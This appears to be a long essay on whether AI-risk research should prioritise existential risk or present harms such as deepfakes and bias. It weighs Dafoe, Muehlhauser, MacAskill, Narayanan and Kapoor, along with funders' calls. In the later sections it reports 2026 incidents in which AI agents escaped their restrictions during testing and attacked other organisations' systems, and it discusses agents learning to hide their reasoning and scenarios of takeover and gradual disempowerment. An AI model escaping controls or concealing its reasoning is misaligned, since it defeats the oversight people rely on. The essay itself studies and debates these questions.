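How broad research should be depends on how much weight a group gives each picture.

| Picture | Where most of the danger lies | What the field should study |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A few developers at the frontier | AI safety, and the conduct of those developers |
| Ecology of systems | Interactions among many systems, companies and people | A wider range of safety and governance problems |
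| General purpose technology | Changes in work, war, markets and government | The same, with help from economists, political scientists and other specialists |

Since the evidence could favour any of these, Dafoe recommended a broad research portfolio. He wanted the field to resemble a metropolis connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, "rather than an isolated island".

A group can't decide whom to hire from the weights alone, because it also matters how many people already study each topic. A group that was 80 per cent confident in the superintelligence picture might still choose a specialist in nuclear deterrence if fifty researchers elsewhere studied superintelligence and none studied deterrence. But universities and defence ministries already employ people who study deterrence, and economists already study inequality. The weights may also have changed since 2020.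 METR's finding that AI has begun to speed up AI research makes rapid self-improvement, and therefore the superintelligence picture, more credible. It doesn't make the other two pictures less likely, because a system that improves quickly can still change labour markets and warfare before it reaches superintelligence.

### Expertise, contacts and the 80 per cent estimate

Dafoe's other argument for breadth concerns what research is for. In his two-stage model, research first produces assets, which later help someone, such as a general, a chief executive or a head of state, make an important decision well. These assets include not only written findings but also the researcher's expertise, reputation and contacts, and the junior colleagues who learn the subject along the way.

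Under what Dafoe calls the product model, the value of research lies mainly in its findings. This suits vaccine research, which is funded to produce a usable vaccine. Dafoe thought the model suited AI governance badly, and estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research came from assets other than the findings. For technical AI safety, he attributed a larger share of the value to findings, but still less than half.

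He explains the estimate using the example of international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on circumstances nobody could foresee. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see that a world with such weapons would need global control. But the attempt in 1945 and 1946 to achieve that control depended on American and Soviet mistrust, technical details and personalities. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly blocked it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly. A paper written in 1935 could hardly have anticipated all this, but an expert whom decision-makers trusted could have adapted to it.

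The 80 per cent figure is Dafoe's own judgement. Dafoe offers no survey, no sample of past decisions and no method for separating the value of a finding from the value of the person who made it. The nuclear example makes it plausible that plans age badly, but it can't show whether the right figure is 80 per cent or 40. The nuclear effort also failed, although some of the world's best experts took part.

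Even if the figure is right, it does not by itself favour work on near-term policy. Suppose a project on controlling AI is worth 100 units, of which 20 come from its findings and 80 from the people it trains and the contacts they make. A deepfake project whose findings do nothing to reduce existential risk would be worth 80 units if it trained people and built contacts equally well. It would have to do those things 25 per cent better to match the control project.

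Near-term work might produce more useful experts. A researcher who helps draft a bill meets officials, learns how a legislature works and finds out quickly whether the advice was any good, while someone who designs a treaty for a technology that doesn't exist yet may wait years for comparable feedback. But the contacts may be the wrong ones. An expert on intimate images would mostly get to know police officers and justice officials, whereas the decision to halt a dangerous AI project would probably fall to people in national security. So the estimate supports good work of almost any kind, and the claim that near-term work produces more useful experts needs a further argument.

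Dafoe thought most people should still aim to produce good research, because that is how they gain expertise and credibility. He did not conclude that the topic hardly matters, and he accepted that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem grows urgent and demands a written solution. That exception matters more now than in 2020, because if OpenAI meets its 2028 target, a government may need a finished emergency plan before today's students have built much of a reputation.

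### How present AI could raise existential risk

An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but does not itself end or cripple humanity. The term comes from Toby Ord, and the usual example is a war between great powers. Such a war might kill only a small part of humanity, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or build worse ones. Dafoe compares risk factors to smoking, because a policy that cuts smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy.

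Dafoe lists several problems that AI might worsen, including nuclear instability, shifts of power between countries, extreme inequality, authoritarian surveillance, a decline in the public's ability to reason together, and the erosion of values through competition. The last was already in his 2018 agenda. A reader replied that competition often improves safety, since people pay more for safe cars and baby products. Dafoe answered that he meant the safety of the developer and the world, not of the customer. Parents who buy a car seat get the protection they pay for, but the danger from AI is shared by its developers and everyone else.

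Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, worked out these indirect routes in more detail. They assumed no AI beyond what existed or was likely soon. Their diagram traces the effects of this AI through cybersecurity, social media and the relations between states, companies and citizens to the familiar sources of existential risk: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental collapse, natural disasters, unaligned AI and permanent repressive government. In one route, social media recommendation systems divide the public, which makes politicians less willing to compromise, and the legislature then fails to pass laws against the next pandemic. In another, rivalry over AI leads states to neglect safety, resulting in an unsafe general AI system.

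The diagram shows that such routes are conceivable, but not how large their effects are. One arrow leads from the training of AI models to climate change, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a single language model. The world emits well over 30 billion tonnes a year, so the model's share was less than one part in 100 million. Models are now much larger, but the arrow still doesn't indicate how much they contribute. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also set aside ways AI might reduce existential risk, such as helping people design vaccines, so their routes can't show whether present AI raises or lowers the total risk.

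### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

In most of those routes, present AI contributes to a catastrophe of another kind, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary AI harms could add up to a catastrophe of their own. The paper distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which an abrupt, very large event occurs, such as a superintelligent system taking over, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Greenhouse gas emissions are similar in that each has almost no effect but together they change the climate.

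Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Fabricated media and personalised propaganda spread until people can barely hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals break into household devices connected to the internet and use networks of them to attack power grids and communications.
3. Automation eliminates nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, rival blocs split the world economy, and surveillance makes people afraid to speak.
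4. An AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents at once.
5. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and their distrust of officials and of each other makes it harder to restore order. Faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications as well.
6. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
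7. Civilisation collapses and never recovers.

The last step in the scenario is the weakest. Each of the other steps has some precedent, at least on a smaller scale, but nothing in the scenario explains why survivors could not rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a failure would spread further and faster, but not why the damage would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from COVID-19.

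*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this requirement explicit: an argument for existential risk has to explain how the possibilities of recovery disappear for good. The paper writes the probability of an existential outcome through a catastrophe as

p(existential) = p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose the chance of the 2040 collapse is 10 per cent. If humanity would recover 99 times in 100, the existential risk is 0.1 per cent. If it would recover only 90 times in 100, the risk is 1 per cent. A tenfold difference in the answer comes from a quantity that the scenario leaves open.

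An earlier step in the chain is also weak. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this sort contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition, although people who lose their jobs or their privacy usually organise, vote, strike and sue. The criticism is a little too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens whose resistance to surveillance provokes more of it. But she never considers in her scenario that resistance might succeed. Resistance is not always reassuring either, since Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

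A related scenario, gradual disempowerment, better explains why a loss might be permanent. As Jedlička describes it, AI systems take over work, culture and administration because they do these things better than people. Institutions then need people less and less, and slowly stop serving them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models one version, in which displaced workers eventually can't afford basic necessities. It is hard to prevent at the source because people want the capable AI that causes it. The loss might last because people whose labour nobody needs would have lost much of their power to bargain for a reversal. The doubtful assumption is that people would let matters go that far while they could still vote and strike.

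Kasirzadeh recommends that researchers give equal attention to how social risks compound and to how a superintelligent system might fail, because she sees nothing that inherently makes the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one. That supports investigating both, but not knowing which is more likely doesn't show that they deserve equal numbers of researchers. She acknowledges that nobody yet has good methods for calculating how small risks combine, or clear thresholds at which they become dangerous. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues more modestly that slow harms from everyday use are easy to overlook and that their low visibility doesn't prove they are unimportant, which leaves open how important they are.

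If recovery is the weakest link, some broad research looks valuable whichever catastrophe people fear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends work on resilience because it could keep an incident with an uncontrolled AI system from becoming irrecoverable. The paper adds that resilience could make officials more willing to shut down critical infrastructure to contain the system, since the shutdown would do less damage. For example, a minister could more easily switch off the networks hospitals use if the hospitals could run for a month without them. Even a group that worried only about loss of control might therefore reasonably hire someone who studied hospital networks.

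### Little agreement about what would help

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021), who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on the subject, described his uncertainty about it and stressed that the views were his own. Since about 2015, he and his colleagues had struggled to find enough good projects to fund. Few people shared their concern for the long-term future, and fewer still had the right skills, so the vast majority of the grants supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share that concern.

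The more basic difficulty was deciding what to aim for. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals did more good than harm. Intermediate goals, such as slower AI progress or a stricter licensing law, matter because of their effect on the final outcome. His colleagues disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would reduce existential risk, and he suspected they agreed less than they had a few years earlier.

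One argument for broader research is that if experts can't tell which goals are right, it seems rash to put everyone to work on the same one. At least one group is more likely to be right if several groups start from different assumptions, and they can notice each other's mistakes.

But the same uncertainty undermines the argument that a broad portfolio reduces existential risk. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten goals, and each is equally likely to lower the risk or to raise it by the same amount. Dividing the money among all ten makes an extreme result less likely, but the expected benefit is still zero. Supporters of breadth need some reason to think that each additional topic helps on average, and Muehlhauser's colleagues could not agree on such a reason even for goals that concerned advanced AI directly. Deepfake law is less directly connected to existential risk, and its effect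 is even harder to predict.

Muehlhauser therefore suggested that people build skills and a deserved reputation over many years, so that they could help once the right policies became clearer. Like Dafoe, he put more emphasis on developing people than on producing findings. He also thought it was hard to design projects that would clarify these questions when the researchers were not thinking about the long-term future. That complicates a research portfolio that relies on outside specialists, since an excellent lawyer might answer a question about liability but miss the part that bears on catastrophe.

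He was preparing for what he called "AI crunch time", a period in which people would make the most consequential decisions. He guessed that, if one came this century, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He also guessed that national security and technology officials, leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip makers would make many of those decisions. If the period has already begun, someone who set out in 2021 to build a reputation should be using it by now, and a new recruit has less reason to spend years building one.

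### How far the funders have moved

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has broadened its work since then but has mostly kept the test of catastrophic risk. The AI governance call that it closed in January 2026 kept that test. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists strategic analysis and threat modelling among the call's subjects, so the funder was still paying people to work out which dangers matter and what might help. In September 2026 Granted AI published Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety initiatives on unsolved problems "that no one owns", which allows new topics as long as they serve AI safety.

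The funder also still funds people and organisations as well as findings. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* supports projects that prepare people to address the risks of transformative AI. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records that the funder, under its old name, recommended about $11.5 million in general support over two years for the institute, a think tank. General support lets the recipient choose its projects, which makes sense if much of the value lies in having a competent organisation ready. But the institute works on AI standards, computing power and international governance, so the grant is better evidence for Dafoe's view of assets than for researching a wide range of topics.

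Coefficient Giving has broadened its funding most clearly outside its AI fund. A call with a deadline in August 2026 offered $10 million to $30 million for projects to improve health and economic outcomes in a world that transformative AI may reshape, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). Coefficient Giving lists this call under its fund for global health and wellbeing. Researchers studying how poor countries could cope with lost jobs can apply on the ground that their work would help people, without having to show any effect on existential risk. This lets Coefficient Giving fund such work alongside research on existential risk, for separate reasons.

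The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, went further in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025). He urged the movement to work on making the transition to a society with AGI go well, not only on preventing AI takeover and engineered pandemics. The further topics he lists include the welfare and rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, coups carried out with AI, the preservation of democracy, gradual disempowerment and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15 per cent of the movement's people should work mainly outside its traditional causes, rising over time to 30 per cent or more.

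MacAskill wants broader research mainly because the newer areas are neglected. Fellowships already train many people for technical AI safety, and some employers pay starting salaries of around $1 million a year, including shares. Hardly anything comparable exists for someone who wants to study AI-assisted coups. MacAskill thinks an extra person in one of the newer areas generally does more good than an extra person in technical safety or safety-related governance. He concedes that these areas can't yet absorb many people, because few organisations work in them.

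MacAskill accepts that most of the other work would achieve less if very powerful AI arrived within about three years. He replies that people should also care about worlds in which it takes longer, where they have more time to influence events and may do so more wisely. He favours directing students towards problems that will still exist after the first dangerous systems appear, because a university student who hears the argument at 20 might need three years to start contributing. He admits that his main arguments look very weak to anyone who thinks AI takeover is highly probable, though he has spoken to people who fear it much more than he does and still agree with him to some degree.

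MacAskill's proposal covers more than AI takeover, but much of it still fits a focus on transformative and existential outcomes. An AI-assisted coup could lead to permanent dictatorship, and gradual disempowerment could deprive humanity of most of its potential. His list omits hiring bias and fraud, and deepfakes could be included only under persuasion or the preservation of democracy, so someone could adopt all of it and still decline to hire the expert on deepfake law.

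Funders have followed him cautiously. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will consider areas from his essay but expects them to be "a small minority of grants".

### Where breadth would stop

Almost any social problem has some connection to existential risk. Better mathematics teaching might give a country more AI safety researchers, and cheaper housing might make its voters less angry and its politics more stable. If any such connection were enough to justify funding, a group worried about extinction could fund almost any policy research, and its concern about extinction would no longer help it choose between projects.

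Dafoe acknowledged that a diverse portfolio still requires priorities, and that choosing them becomes harder when a funder gives most areas some weight instead of none. He offered no rule for choosing them. One reader of his essay doubted that AI governance was a single subject, because knowledge about secret national projects to build superintelligence seemed to have little to do with knowledge about inequality. Another reader answered that the field should specialise once people knew which problems were most pressing. That was reasonable in 2020, but six years later it is hard to keep giving that answer unless somebody has narrowed the list of problems.

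Researchers can use the idea of risk factors to exclude topics as well as include them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that tension between states affected five of their six sources of existential risk, while AI surveillance of citizens affected only one, the possibility of a permanent repressive regime. They tentatively ranked tension between states as more important for research, though they called any such deduction "speculative at best".

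Counting sources of risk is a poor method in any case, because they differ so much in size. Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which Dafoe cites, are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks. By these estimates, a factor that affects only unaligned AI applies to nearly 50 times as much risk as one that affects the other three combined.

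A group could instead estimate the strength of each link between a problem and extinction, then multiply the estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that rivalry between great powers accounts for a tenth of a 5 per cent risk of extinction, that AI-equipped undersea sensors account for a hundredth of the rivalry, and that one researcher could remove a ten-thousandth of the problem with the sensors. The researcher would then remove one part in 10 million of the extinction risk, preventing about 42 expected deaths among 8.3 billion people. Now suppose that distrust of institutions accounts for a hundredth of the risk, that biased hiring accounts for a thousandth of the distrust, and that a researcher on bias could also remove a ten-thousandth of the problem. That work would prevent about 0.4 expected deaths from extinction. Fairer hiring might still be well worth the money because of its benefit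 to applicants.

The numbers are invented, and an advocate could choose more favorable ones. But an advocate who writes them down has to say which links are strong and why. Each extra link multiplies the result by another fraction, so a long chain can matter only if it starts from something with a very large effect on existential risk. A workable stopping rule might therefore require that the chain have few links, that each have some evidence behind it, and that a researcher could change the first one.

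A broad portfolio is also something a whole field maintains. A group that can pay only one researcher can't cover it alone, but it can look at what everyone else is studying and fill the most serious gap. If most people in the field worked on present harms, a supporter of the broad portfolio would have good reason to hire the researcher who works on control.

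## The case for putting present harms first

People who put present harms first care about fairer hiring because it helps job applicants. They don't think research on AI has to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth doing, although many of them agree that extinction would be terrible.

AlgorithmWatch holds a moderate version of this view and doesn't dismiss long-term risks. Loi and colleagues object to treating AGI as inevitable, and to any method of setting priorities that lets a small chance of extinction outweigh every present concern. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, argues more bluntly that AI is causing more and more problems, but that none of them involves "a digital demon that kills us all".

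The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer some of the best arguments for this position, though they don't quite hold it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, as in one of Dafoe's three pictures, and predict that it will change society over decades and under human control. If so, they argue, AI catastrophes matter far less than entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced that they were moving away from writing about present and near-term effects and towards the medium-term future.

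### Harms that have already happened

In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, August 2023), Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender listed harms that AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. Some harm occurs before a product reaches users, because contractors label disturbing material to teach chatbots to avoid it. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that experts had warned about present risks for many years before prominent scientists began warning about AGI.

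Researchers don't have to estimate the probability of harms that have already happened, such as wrongful arrests. Someone who studies deepfake abuse can interview victims, find out where the law failed them and propose a better one. The benefit may be modest, but few things have to happen for the research to produce it.

Loi and colleagues add an argument about rights. They would object to counting a case of deepfake abuse as 0.05 of a life, or as any other fraction of one. On their view, human dignity is not a quantity that a larger one can outweigh, and a benefit elsewhere can't simply cancel a violation of someone's basic rights.

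This is a strong objection to a government that tolerates biased parole decisions because it is busy preparing for superintelligence, but its implications are less clear for a research group that can pay only one researcher. A group that studies AI control fails to help deepfake victims but doesn't violate their rights, and a group that studied deepfakes would likewise fail to help people with other grievances. A supporter of the objection could reply that everyone has a duty to help when others violate people's rights, but an AI catastrophe would also violate rights, including the right to life.

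*Nature*'s editors went further than AlgorithmWatch in a 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They dismissed talk of existential risk as "fearmongering narratives" and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that it was absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once.

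The philosopher Huw Price then developed the reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already follow this rule when they test many healthy people with chest pain, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. NASA did not follow it in 1986, when engineers warned that cold weather could cause the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets to fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

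Price takes no position on how likely an AI catastrophe is. He argues that anyone who wants to set the possibility aside needs to be extremely confident, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident when leading AI scientists disagreed with them. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

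The rule can help people decide whether they may ignore a danger, but not how to divide a budget among the dangers they may not ignore. A one-in-10-million chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 expected deaths. That deserves attention, but it wouldn't obviously justify hiring researchers to work on control rather than deepfakes. For that, a group would need a much higher estimate, such as the 5 per cent from the 2022 survey, and some reason to think its research would help. Price himself recommends a research community that covers both short-term and long-term risks. His argument is a good answer to an editorial's call to stop talking about catastrophe, but it is much weaker against AlgorithmWatch, which made no such call.

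### Whether anyone can check the research

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the company Epic developed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting diagnoses doctors had already made. People could discover the mistake by checking which patients developed sepsis.

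A researcher who predicts what a superintelligent system would do gets no such correction. Narayanan and Kapoor say a sound probability comes from either similar past events, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or a precise model, as when a poker player calculates from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their figures are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. Loi and colleagues similarly criticise "false precision". They argue that multiplying such a judgement by a vast number of future lives produces a result that looks rigorous but mostly conceals ignorance.

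Loi and colleagues also suspect that some dangers get less study because they are harder to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could make governments less able to cooperate, and they might then be unable to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this route to collapse about as plausible as AI misalignment, but think it gets less attention. They acknowledge that this needs empirical research. Until that is done, the comparison between the two routes is a personal judgement, and the route through human rights has more steps, any of which might not happen.

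In response to the complaint about probabilities, Price argues that NASA's engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Price is right that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to decide using whatever rough estimates they have, but this doesn't make the estimates any better.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help establish that. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was practically either zero or one, and further measurements could reveal which. By contrast, no amount of measurement today would settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years.

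The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster progress, objects to labelling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection. Astronomers responded to their uncertainty by taking more measurements, and if uncertainty about misalignment is of the same kind, a group has a reason to hire someone to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They want more funding for research on AI risks, including the questions their own view makes important, and they argue mainly against drastic policies. So the definition weakens the case for banning AI models based on a guess, but it isn't a reason to favour deepfake research over research on control.

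Researchers also have much more to observe than they did in 2023. In 2026, AI agents escaped their restrictions during testing and attacked other organisations' computer systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe differing interpretations of these events. Many in AI safety expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging as agents learn to conceal their reasoning, while many security specialists blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan see evidence that dangerous abilities develop gradually enough for people to respond, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and their behaviour became public long before they could do serious harm.

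These interpretations imply different things about the next few years. If agents improve at concealment faster than people improve at detecting it, Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism will look much less justified. Researchers can also test whether a particular control method would have stopped a past incident, but only if they hear about the incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

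None of this is direct evidence about a system far more capable than people, but it does undermine the claim that research on losing control of AI can't be checked against evidence. Work on present harms still gets faster and clearer feedback, which makes its findings more reliable but doesn't make the subject more important. A group that always chose the question it could check most easily would never study a disaster that had not happened yet.

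Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. In these interviews, the opposing sides differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Better evidence could in principle narrow such disagreements. But most of the podcast's guests are unlike Loi and colleagues, whose objection is partly about values. No measurement of AI systems will settle whether rights can be traded against lives.

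### Company interest

In 2023, hundreds of industry leaders and scientists signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics asked why companies would advertise that their own product might end humanity. *Nature*'s editors answered that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Hanna and Bender called the voluntary promises that companies made to the White House that summer "toothless", and thought they contained hints of theoretical apocalypses while neglecting real harms.

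Loi and colleagues explain why companies have an incentive to issue these warnings. The warnings cost them nothing if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it escapes control and kills everyone. A company that funds research on superintelligence looks responsible, while a company held liable for discrimination or for draining a town's water supply loses money now.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show the danger is imaginary. Burglaries happen even though firms that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of them. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend evaluating a particular risk separately from the politics of risk. Price likewise treats attacks on the motives of people who give warnings as noise, unless those motives affect whether the advice is credible.

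Hanna and Bender complained that OpenAI claimed GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, while refusing to let anyone see the data. Readers have good reason to discount a claim that benefits the company making it and that no outsider can test. That reason doesn't apply to Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whom Price cites as a leading voice on the danger, or to anyone else who doesn't sell AI models.

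Lazar, Howard and Narayanan apply a different test of sincerity in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argue that if the company leaders who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. Since they didn't, the essay concludes that most of them probably saw no such immediate threat. But a leader could sincerely fear the technology and still carry on, expecting a less careful rival to take the lead otherwise, even though that reasoning is convenient for the leader and may be wrong.

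The argument from company interest also depends on the kind of existential risk research. Companies can welcome work on making models follow instructions, because customers want obedient models. Few would welcome the off switch that Barnett and Scher propose, since governments could use it to stop their main business for decades. Loi and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that a focus on extinction never threatens companies' business models. Companies would prefer nobody to study some questions on either side, such as how to halt a training run or how to make a company pay for discrimination.

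After the incidents of 2026, warnings about losing control of AI seem to have made companies less comfortable. Kapoor and Narayanan report a fierce public reaction and credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, a kind of accountability that critics of talk about existential risk had long demanded. This is one episode, and whether such talk usually displaces concern about present harms is a separate empirical question.

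### Who sets the agenda

In the University of Washington article *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker says that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a sexist or racist algorithm will deny them a job, a loan or parole. Industry leaders are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities, and Jecker thinks this affects which dangers they notice. The paper behind the article also cites a 2023 Stanford analysis, which found that authors with ties to industry were writing a growing share of research on AI ethics.

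Someone who has been refused parole may know things that a researcher does not, such as which questions the software used and which answers nobody checked. A group that never speaks to such people can miss the problem. When AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots before regional elections in Germany, it found that their safeguards against misinformation often failed to recognise regional candidates, which an engineer in California might not have thought to check.

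Loi and colleagues add that spending money on preventing extinction rather than discrimination is a political choice. This can be hard to see because nearly everyone opposes extinction, which makes preventing it look like a neutral priority. They prefer methods such as fundamental rights impact assessments, which examine how a system would affect people's rights, state the limits of the assessment and draw on a wide range of people.

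Critics who put present harms first believe that the existential-risk side has too much money and influence. They cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and a fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They give no comparable total for research on present harms, so the $336 million doesn't show which side has more money. The fellow's placement also doesn't show what effect the fellow had.

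The more serious difficulty is that extinction would also kill the people Jecker wants researchers to hear. If AI companies are risking everyone's lives, a refused parole applicant has no more say in that risk than in the parole software. This is a good argument for letting more people help set research agendas, but it doesn't determine what they would choose. Some might put discrimination first, and others might be angrier about the risk to their lives. A research group would have to ask them, then decide how much weight to give the answers when many respondents had never heard of the topics.

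### After the results of 2026

Some earlier arguments assumed that AI was weak, and they have aged badly. Hanna and Bender wrote in 2023 that language models had no ability to reason and resembled enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This also answers the complaint about training data, because no data could have contained a proof that nobody had found. Whatever "understanding" means, critics can no longer dismiss advanced AI by saying that these systems only repeat what they have read.

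Narayanan and Kapoor have also revised their view, though they never claimed that AI was weak. In September 2026 they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, because they had expected most of the risk to come from widespread use. They said they had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, while remaining poor at others. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research.

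They still doubt that this is about to happen. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could show whether their doubt is wrong. In their 2025 essay, they also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and a mathematical proof has little bearing on either prediction.

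Kapoor and Narayanan's main forecast is that organisations will adopt AI slowly, and they meant it to hold even if AI research sped up without limit. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rearrange buildings, work and training around it. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they noted that American economic growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent, as one would expect if adoption were slow. But they also explained that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against a terrorist with a capable model.

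The AI Futures Project argues that even for ordinary uses, the boldest adopters determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals still had no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, yet one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The Project argues that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and that AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models. If most of the danger comes from inside those companies, slow change elsewhere, such as an insurance office taking twenty years to reorganise, hardly matters.

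So it is still plausible that the economy will adopt AI slowly, but that is no longer much of a reason to postpone research on control. The claim that systemic harms matter more than catastrophes always depended on AI being a normal technology, so it weakens as that becomes less certain. The arguments about rights, company interest and representation don't depend on any forecast. Faster progress could strengthen them, since more capable systems can do more damage to people's rights and make the companies that own them more powerful.

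These differences would affect whom a group hired. Someone persuaded by the argument about rights could choose the deepfake researcher even if transformative AI were two years away. Someone persuaded mainly by Narayanan and Kapoor might not choose that researcher at all. In September 2026 the two called for investment in controlling AI agents and in defences against cyberattacks, biological risks and military AI. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from 2024 on 78 election deepfakes, whose title includes the claim that political misinformation "is not an AI problem". The essay doesn't cover sexual deepfakes, but it suggests that they would want to know what a deepfake study could teach before funding it.

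## When does a near-term issue teach something about existential risk?

Supporters of the narrow focus would also want to know what a deepfake study could teach before they funded it, but the exception rule does little to help them judge this. An applicant could write the Future of Life Institute's required plan in an afternoon, and Maas's criterion excludes almost nothing.

### Four questions

The test below, which none of these funders uses, combines concerns that appear separately in the debate, including Dafoe's interest in how similar present and future problems are and the argument about neglect.

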